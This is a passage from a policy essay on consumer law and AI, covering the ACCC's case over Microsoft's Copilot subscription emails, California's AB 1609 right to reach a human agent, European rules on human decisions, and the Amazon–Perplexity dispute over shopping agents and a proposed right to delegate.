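Australian law did not ban dark patterns as such when Microsoft sent the emails, so the ACCC has to show that Microsoft said or implied something false. It alleges three false claims: that subscribers had to accept Copilot to keep their software, that they had to pay more to keep it, and that their only choices were to accept both or cancel. Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law prohibits misleading conduct in general, while section 29 prohibits particular kinds of false statement, including those about price and about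 whether a customer needs something. Of the two, only section 29 carries fines.

Presetting an option is different because it can be done without misleading anyone. Suppose Microsoft had added one sentence to each email: "You can keep your current plan, without Copilot, for A$109." It could still have made the A$159 plan the default, and the ACCC would have had little basis to sue. Given the default effect, many subscribers would still have paid for Copilot.

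Hiding an option is not automatically illegal either, since sellers don't have to tell customers everything. Under Australian law, silence is misleading when people could reasonably expect to be told something that would probably affect their decision. Courts look at the overall impression a message leaves on an ordinary reader. An email that appears to set out readers' choices leads them to expect that it includes all the important ones, so Microsoft's emails put it at greater legal risk than saying nothing would have.

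UK law fits this kind of case better. The CMA's *Unfair commercial practices guidance* says that the ban on misleading omissions covers important information that a business provides unclearly, obscurely or too late. Microsoft told customers about Classic only after they had started to cancel, so "too late" may describe the problem better than "hidden".

Italy's case comes closest to challenging the preset itself. The authority says the way Microsoft communicated the change may be an "aggressive practice" that unduly restricts consumers' freedom of choice. EU law already bans one kind of preset, in which a trader charges for an extra because the customer failed to untick a box. But that rule only covers payments on top of the main price, so a company may avoid it altogether by building a tool like Copilot into the main product.

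### Australia's new law

Australia has since filled part of the gap with a ban on unfair trading practices. Parliament passed it on 2 July 2026, and the Australian Treasury's *Unfair trading tricks and traps to be banned* (2026) says it will apply from 1 July 2027. Gilbert + Tobin's *Australia cracks down on unfair trading practices* (2026) explains that a business must not manipulate a consumer, or unreasonably distort the environment in which the consumer decides, if this causes or is likely to cause them harm. The harm need not be financial, and the regulator does not have to prove that anyone said anything false.

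According to the Parliamentary Library's *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Bill 2026* (2026), the law targets interface design and defaults as well as misleading wording. But its explanatory notes exclude legitimate and generally accepted sales practices. Automatic renewal at a higher price would probably still be lawful if every option were plainly stated, but it would be much harder to defend if the cheaper plan were hard to find.

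Business groups argued that the draft's use of "manipulation" was too vague and that more notices would lead customers to ignore them. Consumer groups said the draft relied too much on disclosure and did too little to make the practices themselves fair. The Microsoft case partly supports the consumer groups, because even a clear email would have left the company free to withdraw Classic the following month.

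The new rules on cancelling could make cheaper plans harder to find, because they allow only steps that are reasonably necessary to end a subscription. A company might respond by removing the page that offers a cheaper plan, which was where Microsoft's subscribers found Classic. Whether this matters will depend on the notices that companies must send when prices change, and the government has left the content of those notices to later regulations.

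### Amazon Prime and the Digital Services Act

In the largest comparable US case, the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in 2023, alleging that its checkout pages enrolled people in Prime without proper consent. The commission also objected to the cancellation process, which Amazon staff called Iliad, after Homer's long epic. Days before the trial in September 2025, a judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by taking billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. Amazon then settled for $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for refunds, without admitting wrongdoing.

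Amazon also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel. These remedies suit Prime because shoppers can still buy from Amazon without it. A Microsoft subscriber who cancelled would lose the office software along with Copilot, so an easy way to cancel is less useful to customers who need most of the bundle.

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act is more broadly worded, but it covers only online platforms, meaning services such as social networks and marketplaces that publish material for their users. It forbids them to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It exempts most small companies and does not apply where the EU's older rules on unfair commercial practices or data protection do. A company selling its own software to consumers falls under the older rules, which helps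 explain why Italy is treating the Microsoft case as an unfair commercial practice.

### Whether a company must keep selling software without AI

Consumer law can punish a company for concealing a plan without AI, make it compensate customers and require clearer messages in future, but it does not generally require the company to offer such a plan. Even if the ACCC wins its case, Microsoft would not have to keep selling Classic. The ACCC warns in its announcement that the options and prices are "entirely in Microsoft's control" and could change at any time.

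A duty to disclose could make such plans rarer. If a company must advertise a cheaper version to everyone, that version costs it more revenue, and the easiest way to comply is to stop selling it. Fear of losing customers discourages this, but only weakly where there are few substitutes. Classic was already fragile. Microsoft told subscribers that it would get security updates but might not get new features, and that they had to keep recurring billing on to stay on it. Of the seven tests, Classic did well on price, allegedly failed on visibility and could not have passed on durability.

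Some laws require an alternative, such as California's right to reach a person in customer service. Competition law can also force a company to sell a product without something it has bundled in. In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to offer a version of Windows without its media player. Microsoft priced it the same as the full version, and hardly anyone bought it. Microsoft later promised to sell its business office suites without Teams, its meeting and chat program, at a lower price. The Commission, having learned from the Windows case, made that promise legally binding in September 2025. The main commitments last seven years.

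The same approach could in principle secure an office suite without Copilot, at a real discount and for a fixed period. But competition law protects rivals' chance to compete, so a regulator would need evidence that bundling Copilot shuts out other AI products, not just that some customers want no AI at all. The CMA (2026) is investigating Microsoft's position in business software and will decide by February 2027 whether to give it strategic market status, which would allow the CMA to impose rules on its conduct. The investigation is about business customers, so even strict rules might leave Microsoft free to choose which plans it sells to households.

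## California's right to reach a person in customer service

From 1 January 2027, large companies must give their Californian customers a way to ask for a person. They must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to offer an appointment within one business day. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, Assembly Bill 1609, on 28 September 2026. Unlike the consumer law used against Microsoft, it requires companies to provide an alternative to AI, but it does not require the person who answers to have the authority to resolve the customer's problem.

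### Who the law covers

The final text of AB 1609 covers any business with more than $500 million in annual US revenue that sells to Californians (reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609*, 2026). A company that has never used AI and answers its phones with a touch-tone menu has the same duties as one that uses chatbots. The March 2026 version applied only to companies that used chatbots, and AB 1609 is known as a chatbot law. In May, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2026) told legislators that it did not think they had meant to include companies that don't use AI, but the wider definition stayed.

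The right depends on the customer's account address, so a student whose account address is in Fresno keeps it while living in New York. It is unclear whether the law covers someone who hasn't bought anything yet and so has no account address. The law excludes free services. A company with both a free and a paid plan might argue that neither is covered, although the more natural reading is that only the free one is exempt.

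Companies must offer human contact only during their regular customer service hours, which the law describes as ten hours a day, five days a week, or eight hours a day, seven days a week. They may never present a chatbot as human. If a reasonable person is likely to be misled, they must also disclose that it is a chatbot.

Hospitals, including their billing departments, and credit reporting agencies are exempt from AB 1609. *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots* (Doctorow, 2026) adds phone companies, internet providers and utilities to the list and calls the exempt industries the worst offenders, but it overstates the exemption for utilities. That exemption covers only services under the state's telecommunications or water rules, and only while the company complies with those rules, so electricity and gas companies are not exempt. The household disputing a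 $15 rise in its internet bill may still get no help from the law if its provider's service comes under the telecommunications rules.

Lines meant only for business customers are exempt too. BSA, the software industry's lobby group, objected in *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer service chatbots* (2026) that the exemption depends on the channel and not on who is calling. An office manager who uses a dedicated business line falls outside the law, but may fall within it when asking the same question through a shared support page.

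A company that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $5,000 for the first violation and up to $10,000 for each one after that. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $10,000 is 0.002% of that revenue. The law does not define a violation, and CalChamber failed to get a clause ruling out penalties for each call. If each mishandled call counts as a violation, 1,000 of them could cost a company nearly $10 million.

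### How five minutes became fifteen

Rick Chavez Zbur, the Democratic assemblymember who wrote the bill, got the idea from trying to fill a prescription. He waited on the phone for hours, then went to the pharmacy himself, according to GovTech's *California Lawmakers Consider 15-Minute Mandate for Reaching a Live Agent*. His first version, announced in his office's *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act*, gave companies five minutes to connect a customer to a person. Lobbyists pushed back, at one point asking for an hour, and Zbur settled on 15 minutes.

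| | March 2026 | April 2026 | Signed in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a person | Within 5 minutes | Good-faith effort within 15 minutes | Good-faith effort within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| Total time on hold | 10 minutes | Good-faith effort to stay within 1 hour | Good-faith effort to stay within 1 hour |
| Telephone line | Required, even of online companies | Unclear | Not required of companies without one on 1 January 2027 |
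| Maximum penalty | $10,000 per violation, for a pattern of violations | $10,000 per violation | $5,000, then $10,000 per violation |

Letting companies choose whether to offer a wait for a person or an appointment was probably a more important concession than the extra ten minutes. The April version gave customers that choice. Under the final law, a company can offer only appointments and connect nobody to a person that day. The final law also dropped the April requirement that companies tell customers how long the wait would be.

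Legislative staff warned in California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) that the phrase "good faith effort" was vague and might be difficult to enforce. Legislators later added a definition, but it helps companies more than prosecutors. A company has made a good-faith effort if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed and intended to achieve compliance. It could therefore regularly exceed the 15 minutes and still comply with the law if its staffing plan was reasonable. CalChamber wanted to drop "designed and intended" because the words might require a court to consider what the company meant to do. The words stayed in, and prosecutors can use them against a company whose plan exists only on paper.

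Two late changes drew less notice. The June version of the bill required a "simple, clear, and conspicuous" way to ask for a person (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *Customer service chatbots*, 2026), but the final text requires only a simple one. The June version also exempted companies that had no telephone line on 1 January 2026. Legislators later changed that date to 1 January 2027, so a company that closed its line during 2026 does not have to reopen it.

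Pharmacies got a separate rule, which lets them comply by returning a call within one business hour.

### The union's case and the companies' case

The western district of the Communications Workers of America, a union that represents telephone and call centre staff, sponsored the bill. In a statement quoted in *Customer service chatbots* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the union argued that AI tools trap customers in loops of scripted answers and fail to understand complicated problems. It warned that people who can't get through may lose work or suffer harm to their health. It also said it wanted to protect its members' jobs.

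The sponsoring union's interest in AB 1609 does not make it wrong about the law. But AB 1609 protects jobs less than the union might have hoped, because the person who answers may be a contractor and may work anywhere in the world. By contrast, a bill proposed by two US senators in 2025 would let customers ask for a transfer to a call centre in the United States. California legislative staff could not verify how many customer service jobs Californians hold.

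The union's claim about customers has better support. In a 2024 Ipsos white paper cited by the privacy committee, 88% of respondents preferred to talk to a human and 35% said chatbots solved their problems effectively. Chatbots have improved a great deal since then, so the 35% figure may be out of date. In another company's 2024 survey of 594 consumers, 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than deal with an AI assistant immediately. But only 16% of that group, or about 13% of everyone asked, would wait 11 minutes or more. The law allows a longer wait than most of those who preferred a person said they would accept.

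CalChamber led an opposition coalition that included insurers, technology companies and debt collectors. It mainly argued that time limits make staff rush. In April, it gave the example of someone who calls to report an account holder's death and asks to transfer the pension. The company has to confirm the death, the caller's identity and their legal authority, and rushing these checks makes fraud easier. CalChamber also argued that the telephone is often the worse channel, because customers can't show documents over it and companies accumulate sensitive information in call recordings. The banks' and credit unions' associations had at first offered to drop their opposition if legislators amended the bill, but by June they had signed the coalition's letter opposing it.

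The pension example is a good argument against the original ten-minute limit on hold times, but a much weaker one against the final law, which lets a company book an appointment and requires only reasonable efforts.

The other main objection was cost. Manufacturers pointed out that their calls come in bursts, for instance after a product fault, and said that a strict limit would force them to keep enough staff for the peaks. Suppose 100 staff each handle ten calls an hour, or 1,000 in total. If 1,250 people call during one hour, 250 are still waiting at the end of it, and the last of them waits 15 minutes. With a five-minute limit, the same staff could handle only about 1,083 calls. The compromise therefore lets a company handle an hour-long surge of 25%, compared with 8% under the first version, and a larger surge with appointments.

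CalChamber also argued that companies have no reason to keep customers waiting, because they don't want dissatisfied customers. Doctorow replies that this holds only where customers can easily leave. A company whose customers are stuck with it saves money when they give up on a complaint. That seems right, and it explains why the law may be needed more for a bank or an electricity company than for a shoe shop, although AB 1609 treats them alike.

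The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, did not dispute that people struggle to reach a human. In *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), it argued for a standard based on whether the customer's problem gets solved, by a person or by software. It also pointed out that the bill did not make companies record how long people waited, so prosecutors would have to rely on complaints. The final law does not require those records either.

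### One customer and a double charge

Suppose a large retailer charges a customer in Fresno twice for a $400 washing machine. The customer opens the chat on the retailer's website at noon on a Tuesday, and the chatbot replies that there was only one sale.

The customer now has to ask for a person. The law allows the retailer to rely on "commonly understood commands", such as typing "representative", and doesn't require the feature to be conspicuous, so the chat window may not mention it. Some customers will close the window without guessing the right word. The law also doesn't forbid a fee for speaking to a person, though a company that introduced one would attract attention.

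Once the customer asks, the retailer can connect them by 12:15 or give them an appointment within one business day. If the customer gets through, the retailer should try not to keep them on hold for more than 15 minutes at a time or an hour in total. Zbur defended the 15 minutes by saying that someone should be able to call in their lunch hour and get the problem dealt with, but the Fresno customer could spend that whole hour in queues without the retailer breaking the law.

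Customers who write an email, fill in a web form or leave a voicemail have no 15-minute limit at all.

The person who answers may be unable to help. AB 1609 defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides direct service or support, but does not specify what that person may decide. In June, CalChamber asked legislators in *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026) to settle whether any live representative was enough or whether the representative had to be able to resolve the issue. Legislators left the question open. Doctorow describes call centres whose staff must follow scripts that almost never lead to a solution, and argues that the staff are there for customers to get angry at. If the retailer's front-line staff can refund $50 and the customer wants $400, reaching them quickly is not much use. The limit on total waiting time gives some protection against endless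 transfers, but it doesn't oblige anyone to pay the refund.

The staff member may also be reading out an AI system's answer. This is lawful and can help the customer. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support staff at a software company that gave some of them replies suggested by an AI system. Staff with the suggestions solved about 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained the most. But those staff were free to ignore the suggestions. If the retailer's staff see the same wrong record as the chatbot and are not allowed to depart from it, the customer waits 15 minutes for a person and gets the same answer.

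If a retailer never puts a customer through to a person, the customer can complain to a prosecutor but cannot sue under AB 1609. The customer may have little evidence, because the retailer does not have to keep a log, and Doctorow warns that recording the call could break California's law on consent. A customer who lost money might still try suing under the state's general unfair competition law, which has let people sue over breaches of statutes that give them no right to sue. Otherwise, enforcement depends on a prosecutor deciding to act. California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) estimated that enforcement would cost the state's justice department at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and nothing if the attorney general chose not to enforce the law.

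New York City has proposed rules that deal with the evidence better. According to Davy (2026) in *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law*, businesses would have to offer a simple way to reach a human, make sure that their automated systems give relevant help, and keep logs. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* points out that the logs would show which customers reached a person and which only joined a queue, but not whether anyone then corrected the charge.

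### Spain, Brussels and distance selling in finance

Spain's customer service law, Law 10/2025, is stricter than California's about waiting times. Parliament passed it in December 2025 and gave companies a year to adapt, so its main duties take effect at almost the same time as AB 1609. It applies to large companies and to providers of basic services such as energy, water, transport and telecommunications, including some of the industries that California left out. Companies cannot make a recorded or automated system the only way to get help. When callers want personal attention, companies must answer 95% of the calls within three minutes on average, and they generally have 15 working days to resolve a complaint.

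The Spanish deadline for resolving complaints matters more than the three-minute limit on waiting. A company can meet the waiting limit by hiring people who can only apologise, but to resolve complaints by a deadline it has to give somebody the authority to decide them. The company can still decide against the customer, but the customer then has an answer to take to a regulator or a court.

The EU's rules for financial services sold at a distance are narrower. They come from a 2023 directive and began to apply on 19 June 2026. They give consumers a right to human intervention when a company uses online tools such as chatbots or automated advice. The right mainly covers the period before the consumer signs, when the company has to explain the product well enough for the consumer to judge whether it suits their needs. After that it applies only "in justified cases". Someone choosing a savings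 product can ask a person what the charges are, but if they dispute a fee two years later, they would first have to show that the case is justified. If a more specific EU law on a product has its own rules on explanations, those apply instead.

In the Brussels region of Belgium, the right covers public services. The regional parliament passed an ordinance in January 2024 that moves administrative procedures online but requires public bodies to keep alternatives, including a counter, a telephone service and post. The ordinance covers digital services in general, not AI specifically, and protects people who can't or won't use a computer at all. Campaigners objected to an exception for measures that would place a disproportionate burden on the public body. Public bodies could be more tempted to use that exception each year, since each counter visit costs more as fewer people use the counter.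 Brussels residents who dislike the counter service can't switch to another town hall, so the case for making everyone share the cost is stronger for public services than for a retailer.

All of these rules guarantee contact with a person. None of them guarantees that a person will make the decision.

### A right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation comes closer to that. Since 2018 it has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic refusal of credit is the standard example. A dispute over one washing machine probably isn't significant enough.

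Under three exceptions to Article 22, a company may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. For many customers, Article 22 therefore works as a right to have a person review an automated decision.

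The word "solely" creates a loophole, because a company can have an employee approve whatever the system recommends. The EU's highest court closed part of it in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. Article 22 still applies when an employee always follows the score. AB 1609 has no equivalent rule, so an employee who always repeats the chatbot's answer still counts as human contact.

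In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the article so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. The 2018 wording applies unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt the change. In consumer lending, however, the EU has strengthened the right. Under a directive that has applied since 20 November 2026, loan applicants can ask for an explanation and a human review of the decision if the lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically. These rights belong to the person affected, whereas the EU AI Act places oversight duties on the organisations that build and use the systems.

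The United States has no general law like Article 22. The nearest federal model was the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House published in October 2022. Its last principle was that people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human alternative "where appropriate", and should have access to a person who can quickly consider and remedy problems. It cited customer service as an industry that had successfully combined chatbots with human support. The Blueprint was never binding, but it called for a person with the means to fix problems, which AB 1609 does not. It also called for the human fallback to be maintained and its operators trained, so it would have covered durability and skill as well as access.

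### Whether a human decision is better

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, finds no general justification for such a right. He considers accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and harm to others. On each, he argues, machines do not always do worse than people. People are often inconsistent and biased, and they can't always explain their decisions either. Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right, enforceable in court, to a well-calibrated machine decision.

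The evidence largely supports him on accuracy when the task is to predict something from data. The psychologist William Grove and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies, mostly from medicine and psychology, that compared experts' judgments with statistical formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts were clearly more accurate in only a small minority of studies.

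Human review can even make a fairly good system worse. Suppose a bank's model refuses 1,000 loan applicants and is right about 900 of them. All of them ask for a person. The reviewers reverse 60 of the 100 wrong refusals but also 90 of the 900 right ones, so the number of mistakes rises from 100 to 130. The review is still worth having if wrongly refusing a loan does more than one and a half times as much harm as wrongly granting one, which may well be true for someone who needs a car to get to work. But human review is not obviously the safe choice here, and other borrowers may pay for the bad loans.

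The example assumes that the reviewers have only the data the model had. A reviewer who can look at a new payslip, or learn that two people with the same name share a credit file, may do far better than the model. This was a strong practical reason to want a person in 2020, because the prediction systems Huq was writing about could not use facts missing from their data. The reason is weaker in 2026, because a chatbot can ask the Fresno customer for a bank statement, read it and find the second payment. If the retailer lets the chatbot issue refunds, it may settle the matter before a person would have answered the call.

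Huq's objection is weaker against AB 1609 than against Article 22. AB 1609 gives customers another way to be heard when the chatbot has failed them. Customers who find the chatbot quicker can keep using it, and the law doesn't take any decisions away from machines. Being able to reach a person can be worth having even if the chatbot is right more often than the staff, as long as the two don't make the same mistakes. They will make the same mistakes if the staff can only repeat what is on the screen.

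Apart from accuracy, some people want to explain themselves to a person who can understand how the mistake has affected them and who is answerable for the reply. Huq doubts that this supports a general right, since officials often decide cases without meeting anyone. That objection is fair for a parking fine but less convincing when someone is trying to sort out a dead parent's pension. This difference suggests that the right should depend more on what is at stake than on the company's revenue.

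A standard based on solving the customer's problem, as the Reason Foundation proposed, would fit Huq's view better than a 15-minute limit. But it is hard to decide who should judge whether a problem has been solved. A company that counts every closed chat as a success would meet the standard without refunding anyone. New York's proposal would make businesses count customers who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. That count is harder to manipulate, but it misses customers who give up.

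## Shopping and booking agents, and the claim to a right to delegate

An AI agent can shop, book or fill in forms through its user's existing account. Amazon lets customers order by hand but objects when another company's agent orders for them, and it has sued the AI company Perplexity over this. Some scholars propose a legal right to delegate. Such a right would give people a choice that platforms can currently refuse them, but it could also make acting by hand useless wherever people compete for something scarce.

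### How an agent uses someone's account

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer and opens pages like any other browser. It also has an optional agent called the Assistant. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) describes how the Assistant works. If a customer asks it to find a phone charger on Amazon, for example, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for moving around the site. The browser then requests the next page from Amazon, as it would if the customer had clicked.

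OpenAI's dots also act through the user's accounts, and OpenClaw, another agent, can control a browser where the user is already logged in.

Comet and dots use pages built for people, so their users can always go back to clicking. Customer service is closer to making an agent the main route, since companies often have one respond first. Shops might do the same for competitive reasons. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) worry that platforms will block outside agents and push customers towards the platform's own. Those customers could still delegate, but only to an agent that works for the seller.

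### Amazon against Perplexity

Before Perplexity released its Comet browser in 2025, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products were not allowed in Amazon's store, but Perplexity went ahead. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string. A string identifying Perplexity's agent would have let Amazon block it, and Perplexity chose not to send one. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

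In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of Amazon accounts, though the judge thought the case was close. The judge reasoned that the agent had the customer's permission but not Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, suspended the order during the appeal and cancelled it on 4 August.

The appeals judges held that the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as a tool. The hacking law applies to "whoever" enters a computer without authorisation, and the judges took "whoever" to mean a person or a company. Perplexity is a company, but its servers receive screenshots from the customer's computer and never contact Amazon's computers directly.

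Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers direct the agent, and that Perplexity itself says the Assistant behaves like an efficient human shopper. Amazon relied on an earlier case in which the same court held a company liable for sending messages through its users' Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop. The judges answered that the court had assumed access in that case without discussing it. This distinction is narrow and may not protect every agent. A dot has its own virtual computer, so if OpenAI's machines contact a shop directly, the shop could argue that OpenAI itself is gaining access.

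Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's agent "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint alleging that Perplexity made a statement to the appeals court that was contradicted by data from its own servers. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon has also blocked Meta's Muse from its store.

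The August ruling concerned only a temporary order, so Amazon could still win the case. The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to let agents in. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, points out that Amazon can still set rules through its terms of service. It can also keep blocking the agents it detects. For now, a customer's option to send an agent to Amazon is little more than a formal one.

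### The proposed right

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose that account holders should be able to have an automated agent do what they may already do by hand. The right has four conditions:

- **Revocable:** the user can withdraw the agent's permission at any time.
- **Identity-preserving:** the account stays in the user's name, and the agent only represents them.
- **Scope-limited:** the agent may do only what the user is entitled to do and has authorised.
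- **Mode-specific:** the right concerns how someone uses an account and gives no new access to the platform's data or systems.

An agent that compares chargers and orders one at its user's request would qualify, but not one that copies Amazon's whole catalogue or gets around its security checks.

Zhang and Xu argue that a shop's power to block agents can discourage developers from investing in them. Suppose a developer spends $1 million making an agent work well on one shop's website. The shop can then threaten to block the agent unless the developer gives up most of the profit. Developers who expect this will spend less, which economists call the hold-up problem. An unconditional right to delegate would solve this problem but create another, because the developer would not bear all the losses when its agent leaks data or overloads the site.

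Zhang and Xu suggest certification as a compromise. A platform would have to admit any agent that met published standards for security, record-keeping, number of requests and the like, but could refuse the rest. In their simulation of a shopping market, developers invest 47% of the ideal amount when the platform decides and 94% under certification. Certification beat both a platform veto and an unconditional right in 13 of 14 versions of the model. But Zhang and Xu chose the model's parameters rather than estimating them from real markets, so the simulation only illustrates their argument.

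Who issues the certificates would matter a great deal. A shop knows its own systems best, but if it sells its own agent, it has a reason to refuse certificates to competing agents. Zhang and Xu favour independent auditors under public oversight in such cases.

Boulos (2025), in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, bases the claim on liberty. Platforms already use AI on their customers, such as when an airline's algorithm adjusts fares to get the most money from each traveller. An agent working for the traveller could search across dates and airlines and restore some balance, but only if the airlines gave it access. Boulos argues that existing law is little help. Antitrust law deals with monopolies, while blocking agents is an industry-wide practice. Discrimination law doesn't fit either, because platforms block everyone's agents alike.

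Pattison, Boulos and colleagues compare an agent to a browser, and argue that a shop should not care whether a customer uses an agent, just as it should not care which browser the customer uses. They add that agents should identify themselves, platforms should disclose how they treat agents, and any restriction should address a concrete risk in the least restrictive way. By these standards, Amazon may well have been wrong to block the Assistant, but Perplexity was also wrong to send it to Amazon's site without identifying it.

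The browser comparison is less convincing on cost. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one request may generate 20 times the traffic of a human user. An agent may also skip the advertisements that help pay for the site. Pattison and colleagues would allow limits based on real costs but doubt that protecting advertising justifies a ban, since people may already use ad blockers. They want new legislation, partly because US courts generally do not make companies help their rivals. Senator Mark Warner published a draft bill on access for agents in June 2026.

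Boulos is head of policy at Imbue, which builds tools for AI agents, and so has a commercial interest in the outcome. The argument about loyal agents is still good, but it assumes that the agent's maker is more loyal to the customer than the shop is.

### Lobel's case for a duty to automate

The law professor Orly Lobel (2024) goes much further in *Automation Rights*. Lobel argues that where AI outperforms people, there should be a right to demand it and a duty to use it, and that in some circumstances the law should prohibit human intervention.

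Lobel begins by arguing that lawmakers apply a double standard. They ask whether AI makes mistakes but seldom whether the people now doing the job make more. A fair comparison would also cover how many people each can serve, how well each can explain its decisions, how easily others can trace failures, how fast each improves and who is liable. People are not obviously better on any of these, and updating one system, for example, is easier than retraining a thousand officials.

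Keeping the worse decision-maker does more harm as the stakes rise, yet legislators tend to demand more human control when the stakes are higher. People's preferences don't settle the matter, because people overestimate their own judgement. Lobel cites experiments in which patients gave up better care to have a human decide. A preference for human control can also harm others, as when a human driver hits a pedestrian whom an automated car would have avoided. Aviation offers a precedent for requiring automation, since aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying.

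Lobel's best example may be clearing criminal records. Many people are entitled to have an old conviction cleared but have to apply for it. If the state cleared these convictions automatically, the people with the least time, money and confidence would benefit most.

AI has become much more capable since Lobel wrote in December 2024, so it now outperforms people at more tasks. But some of Lobel's evidence is weaker than it looks. Lobel cites the US road safety agency's figure that human error causes 94% of serious crashes, but the agency warns in its own report against treating that figure as a measure of what caused the crashes. In the child welfare study Lobel cites, the software assisted caseworkers and did not replace them, so the study supports using AI but not removing the caseworkers.

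Clearing records automatically removes a form that hardly anybody wants to fill in. A ban on human drivers or diagnosticians would remove an option that some people want. Such a ban is easiest to defend where people agree on what a good result is and where mistakes hurt others. Shopping meets neither condition, because a person who chooses a poor toaster harms nobody else and is the best judge of what they wanted from it. Someone could therefore accept Lobel's argument about cars and still think that people should be free to do their own shopping, even if they do it badly.

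### When agents get to the appointments first

A right to delegate and a right not to delegate are compatible in principle. A right to delegate would stop a platform from requiring people to click for themselves, and a right not to delegate would stop it from requiring them to use an agent. Zhang and Xu defend only the right to delegate, but someone who should be free to choose how to use an account should presumably be free to use it without an agent. Only a duty to automate, such as Lobel's, directly contradicts the right not to delegate.

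One person's delegation can affect people who don't delegate. Zhang and Xu give the example of an agent in a messaging app, which may read messages from people who never agreed to this. The problem is worse when something is scarce.

Suppose 300 people want 100 appointments at a clinic, each person asks for one, and agents always book before people do. If nobody uses an agent, 33% of people get an appointment. If 30 people use agents, all 30 get appointments, and the other 270 people compete for the remaining 70, so 26% of them succeed. Once 100 people use agents, nobody booking without one gets an appointment.

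| People using agents | Chance with an agent | Chance by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 33% |
| 30 | 100% | 26% |
| 100 | 100% | 0% |
| 200 | 50% | 0% |
| 300 | 33% | – |

With 30 agents in use, anyone who switches to one raises their own chance from 26% to 100%, so people who would rather book by hand have a strong reason to stop. When all 300 have switched, the average chance is back to 33%. They have saved some time, but if each pays $20 for the agent, they have spent $6,000 in total on the same 100 appointments. The people with the fastest agents will probably get the appointments. Pattison and colleagues cite early evidence that weaker agents get worse deals when they negotiate with stronger ones, so people who can afford better agents may get better results.

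Certification would not prevent any of this, because each agent in the example has its user's permission, stays within its scope and makes a single request. The comparison with browsers fails here too, because having a faster browser has rarely determined who gets to see a doctor. The example does not apply to plentiful goods, though. If a shop has enough chargers for everyone, an agent that orders one in two seconds takes nothing from a customer who needs ten minutes.

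A lottery would remove the advantage of speed. The clinic could collect requests for a day, accept one per patient and draw 100 names, giving everyone a 33% chance however they applied. The clinic would not need to know who had used an agent. It would still have to handle urgent cases separately, and patients would wait a day for an answer. Agents also make it easy for people to apply for things they only half want. If agents raised the number of applicants to 600, everyone's chance would fall to 17%, so the clinic might need to charge people who don't turn up.

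Suppose the clinic reserves 50 of its 100 appointments for people acting by hand. With 100 agent users, the agents take the other 50 appointments, and 50 of the 200 people acting by hand (25%) get one. With only 30 agent users, the reserve changes nothing, because the agents leave 70 appointments anyway. The clinic also has to tell people from agents, which is difficult when agents can imitate human scrolling and mouse movements. It could take the reserved bookings at a counter, but it would have to staff the counter.

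Pattison and colleagues accept that some online spaces, such as support groups, may need to keep agents out, but they treat these as exceptions that need concrete justification. A clinic would have a good justification if its patients could no longer book by hand. Even so, a lottery is the better remedy in most cases, because it protects people who act without agents and doesn't restrict anyone else's choice of tool.

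### What people want to hand over

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults how much of a task they would want AI to do if it could do all of it. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios in nine areas of life. Each person rated one scenario from each area on a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (the entire task), which gave 2,601 ratings.

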